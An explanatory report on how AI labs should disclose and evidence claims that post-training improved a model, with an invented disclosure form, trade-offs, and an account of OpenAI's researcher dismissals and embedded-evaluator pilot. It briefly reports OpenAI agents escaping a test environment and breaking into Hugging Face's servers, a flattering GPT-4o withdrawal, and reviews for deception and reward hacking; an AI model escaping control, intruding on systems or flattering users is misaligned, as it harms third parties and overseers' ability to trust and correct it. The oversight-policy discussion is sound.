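The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a way to enforce some of this. At least a week before release, a company would give an outside auditor access to a checkpoint and name the tests it wants run. The auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company wanted its own software used, the auditor could also run a standard set-up and report both scores. But a week before release is late to name the tests, because the lab has probably already run them itself and can pick the ones on which its model scored well.

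### What a lab can claim without a before-and-after test

A lab that hasn't tested the same model before and after the training should claim only that the new model differs from the old one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match, and these questions lead to the same rule.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. A paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, based on a Western blot, a test that shows how much of the protein the cells contain. But treated cells might contain less of the protein because they break it down faster, so the test doesn't prove the claim. Similarly, a difference between two AI products doesn't show what caused it.

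| Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Two released models, tested under comparable settings | The new model scores higher than the old one |
| One model before and after a stage of training | This round of training raised this model's score on this test |
| Several training runs with a method and several without it | The method raises scores on this test for models of this kind |

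Under this rule, OpenAI could still have written that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six of its tests for teenage users, and that it had added new safety training for those users. It would also have had to say that it had not measured the effect of that training separately. Without that sentence, most readers would infer that the training caused the improvement.

The term "change in score" avoids two problems with "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines* notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. AI companies also use the word inconsistently, sometimes for what a model adds to people's abilities and sometimes for the difference between two models.

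### The form filled in for an invented update

The model and all the figures in this example are invented. A lab releases Heron 2.1 and wants to claim that a round of reinforcement learning in July made the model better at science and more reliable.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoints | A (June 12) and B (July 8), with hashes. The released model has B's weights plus a safety filter that was off during testing |
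| 2. Training stages | One round of RLVR on mathematics and science questions |
| 3. Settings | Five prompts tried on each checkpoint with practice questions; temperature 0.7; limit of 16,000 tokens. With A's best prompt: A 71.0%, B 74.2%. With B's best prompt: A 66.5%, B 75.0% |
| 4. Uncertainty | 1,000 questions, four answers to each. Gain with each checkpoint's best prompt: 4.0 points, paired standard error 1.0 |
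| 5. Planned tests | 12 tests, listed on July 9. One dropped on July 11 because the grading software failed on both checkpoints. Of the other 11, four scores rose, five showed no clear change and two fell |
| 6. Variants | Six, compared on practice questions. Only the chosen one took the reported test |
| 7. Item-level results | 16,000 marks published; question texts lodged with an outside evaluator |
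| 8. Calibration | ECE 0.04 before and 0.11 after (chosen answers, ten bins of equal width); Brier score 0.17 before and 0.18 after |
| 9. Contamination | 40 test questions found in the RLVR data. Score on these: 60% before, 95% after |
| 10. Regressions and corrections | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.5%; recall from long documents fell from 88% to 84%. Emotional reliance not tested. No corrections |

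The lab could truthfully have advertised a gain of 8.5 points by using B's prompt for both checkpoints. With the best prompt for each, the gain is 4.0 points, or 40 additional right answers. Of these, 14 are on the 40 leaked questions. The other 26 are on the remaining 960 questions, a gain of 2.7 points. If the paired standard error on those 960 questions is also 1.0, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.7.

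The claim about reliability fails because, although B makes fewer mistakes than A, its calibration error nearly tripled and its Brier score got slightly worse. The lab can claim that this round of training raised Heron's science score by about 2.7 points, and should add that the model became more overconfident and refuses more harmless requests. (An ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but the lab can see it in the calibration bins.) With only one training run, the lab can't claim that the method would do the same for another model.

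### Trade secrets and copying by rivals

Post-training methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Competitors can buy similar chips and collect similar text, so how a lab turns a base model into a product may be what sets it apart. Even scores alone can help competitors. If a lab reveals that one stage added 20 points and another added nothing, they learn where to spend their money without paying for the failed experiment. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists the loss of trade secrets among the main risks of outside access.

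Most of the ten items concern measurement, however, and item 2 requires only the names of the stages. Meta named them for Llama 4: SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The point about scores is a good reason not to demand a result after every stage, but a claim about one stage needs results from only two checkpoints. A lab that considers even these results too revealing to publish can't reasonably expect credit for the method, since they are the only evidence that it worked. It can still drop the causal claim and announce that its new model scores higher than its old one.

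Publishing a frontier model's full answers would also give competitors training data. DeepSeek, for example, improved small models by training them to imitate R1's written solutions. Labs could avoid most of this problem by publishing only a question number, a 1 or a 0 for correctness, and the model's confidence for each answer. Readers could then recompute the gain, its paired error and the ECE of the chosen answers, but the data would be almost useless for imitation.

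### Misuse and leaked test questions

Disclosing some details could cause serious harm. Attackers could use a list of the jailbreaks that still work after safety training. The checkpoint from before that training may answer dangerous questions that the released model refuses, and sending its weights to an evaluator would create another place someone could steal them from.

For such tests, the lab should publish totals and give the details to an outside body that vouches for them, as STREAM allows. Canada's ISED recommends transparency by default but makes a similar exception. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises ISED's advice as "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as datasets on biological or cyber threats and insights into jailbreaks. The evaluator can test the checkpoint without receiving the weights, through an interface that the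 lab controls, which the NTIA report also suggests as a way to reduce the risks.

A newly discovered weakness can justify delaying disclosure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible, but without a deadline a lab could hold back an embarrassing result until the model is obsolete. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days, which would be a reasonable limit here too.

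Publishing test questions can also ruin a test, since the next model may train on them. If a disclosure rule ruined all the good tests, everyone would know less about the models. Labs can avoid this by publishing scores without the questions, but then readers can't check for faulty questions. A compromise is to publish a random sample of questions and remove those questions from the test. If readers find no faults in a sample of 50, up to about 6% of the rest could still be faulty.

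Evaluators have to protect their questions from the lab as well, because testing a model on the lab's servers means sending the questions there. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluator also has privacy. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that runs benchmarks of proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. If this works at scale, a lab could prove a result on secret questions without either side handing over its secrets.

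### Cost and speed

Labs release models every few weeks, so a form that takes a month to complete would often describe a model the lab had already replaced. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often run and review safety tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Adding disclosure requirements could therefore lead to more mistakes.

McCaslin and colleagues nevertheless think that a common standard would make reporting more efficient, because teams would no longer have to work out what to include. The extra computing is also cheap for ordinary benchmarks, since the lab has to test an additional checkpoint but not train one. The 16,000 answers in the Heron example, at 10,000 tokens each, come to 160 million tokens, which would cost $1,600 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

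Some tests are much more expensive. In Anthropic's biology exercise, for example, teams of people worked for up to 16 hours. Repeating it with an earlier checkpoint would require new participants, so a lab should be free to run such a test once and limit its claim accordingly. Paperwork should not delay urgent repairs, so a lab could release them at once and complete the form within 30 days. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, even a day's delay would have left users with a model it knew was faulty.

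### Base models that can't follow instructions

Requiring a "before" score could cause the error the standard is meant to prevent. If the base model scores too low because it can't follow the test's format, the lab will report an inflated gain that appears to meet the standard. Labs could also keep looking for a better base-model prompt indefinitely, so "equal effort" has no obvious stopping point.

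This objection is right about many base models, but not every claim about post-training requires a comparison with a base model. A lab measuring the effect of a late round of reinforcement learning should use the checkpoint from just before that round, which can usually follow instructions. A lab measuring post-training as a whole could first give a copy of the base model a small amount of SFT that teaches only the answer format. The comparison would then leave out the gain from formatting, which the lab would have to state. For RLVR, a training run with random rewards is another control.

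Sometimes a lab has no fair comparator, as may be the case for GPT-6 Astra's safety training for teenagers. The lab should then either test the new training on a smaller model and report the result as a finding about that model, or drop the causal claim.

### Box-ticking

Labs could satisfy all ten items and still mislead. A lab might choose an easy test, list 200 benchmarks in its plan so that no omission stands out, and then present the completed form as proof of quality. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored evaluation reports only on the thoroughness of their disclosure, so a report that openly stated and justified a lack of any independent review would get full marks for that part. The COMPare audit found that some journals did little to enforce a checklist they had endorsed.

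No form can prevent a lab from choosing a poor test, but some entries are much harder to fake than others. Someone outside the lab can check a hash, a dated list or a file of marks. A lab that lists 200 tests has to publish 200 results or explain why some are missing. The number of variants, the search for leaked questions and the list of known regressions are weaker entries because readers have to trust the lab, so these most need an outside check. The entries should not be combined into a total score, since a lab could use nine easy ones to make up for a missing comparator.

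### Which items should yield

| Item | When it should yield | What the lab still publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages (2) | Details would reveal the recipe | The names and order of the stages |
| Equal settings (3) | The base model can't take the test | Results for a later checkpoint, and the reason for choosing it |
| Number of runs (4) | The test needs human participants | The number of participants and a margin of error |
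| Variants (6) | The exact number would reveal research plans | A range, such as 10 to 50 |
| Item-level results (7) | Answers or questions could be misused, copied or leaked | Marks, or a third party's statement if even those are sensitive |
| Regressions (10) | The lab hasn't yet fixed a security weakness | A notice that a finding is pending, with details within 90 days |

A range for the number of variants costs readers little, because the bias from picking the best score grows slowly after the first ten.

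Three items should stay mandatory despite the objections: the identity of the checkpoints (1), the dated list of tests (5) and the search for leaked questions (9). They reveal almost nothing about how the lab trained the model, and without them a reader can't tell what the lab compared, whether it chose which result to report after running the tests, or whether the model had seen the questions. The calibration item (8) applies only to claims about reliability, which a lab can avoid making. The wording rule should have no exceptions, since following it takes no extra work.

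### Ways of checking compliance

| Who checks | What they can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, using public data | Wrong calculations, missing results, unsuitable bins | The data can't show that the lab ran the test as described |
| Outside evaluators with private access | The wrong checkpoint, a weak "before" test, undeclared variants | The lab decides what they see and may limit what they publish |
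| Regulators | Missing documents and false statements, with legal power to demand evidence | They keep much of it confidential, and current laws focus on severe risks |
| Journals | Causal claims without adequate evidence | Labs never submit most of their system cards and launch posts |

Public data is the easiest check to provide and should be the default. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that journals with data-sharing rules publish more reproducible results. It also cites an estimate that about a quarter of articles in fields with such rules contain non-trivial coding errors. These errors are a reason to share data, since outsiders can find them only if they have the files.

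Journals could require the ten items for any paper that credits a gain to post-training and reject papers that omit them, which would make the standard stronger than a voluntary checklist. This would cover reports like DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1, but not product announcements, which companies can publish without a journal's approval.

Regulators could make labs keep the earlier checkpoint, since nobody can test one that the lab has deleted. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month in ordinary cloud storage. Protecting the file from theft costs more, but a lab already has to protect the weights of its released models.

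Evaluators with private access could check nearly every item, including variants and abandoned tests missing from the public file. Labs accept the idea in principle, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. But access can produce little useful evidence. As the title of a 2026 Brookings piece says, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator may not be allowed to run the decisive test, or may run it but have no right to publish the result.

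Readers therefore need to know the terms of access, which evaluators have seldom reported in full. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute) scored zero on selection and payment.

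*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluators are in effect subordinate to the companies because they depend on the companies for access. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests funding non-profit auditors from several sources, so that no single funder is indispensable. Even then, a lab could refuse the auditors access unless the law gave them a right to it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI and the first embedded evaluators

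In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incident.

Within weeks of the promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had worked on it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of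 misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company did not disclose its specific reasons.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. The letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

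Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an interest in defending themselves, and a company may have legal reasons to keep a personnel investigation private. Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, especially if, as the letter claims, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation.

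Whoever is right, the dispute could make disclosures harder to check. Evaluators are most likely to learn of abandoned tests or uncounted variants from the people who worked on them, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say little. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Such rules would protect both employees and confidential material.

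Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access. METR's work continued, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four organisations in a pilot, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. But the access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to the narrower terms.

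Transluce's part of the pilot comes closest to checking claims about post-training. The non-profit's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and reward hacking after post-training. Transluce's staff can study selected tests, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the raw reasoning of a handful of models. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings.

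OpenAI approves the staff, however, and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that exist only inside the company, which normally include checkpoints from before post-training. Even if OpenAI let Transluce test such a checkpoint, Transluce probably could not publish the comparison that a causal claim needs. OpenAI could solve this with an exception for earlier checkpoints of released models, limited to total scores if necessary. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so they could still add the exception.
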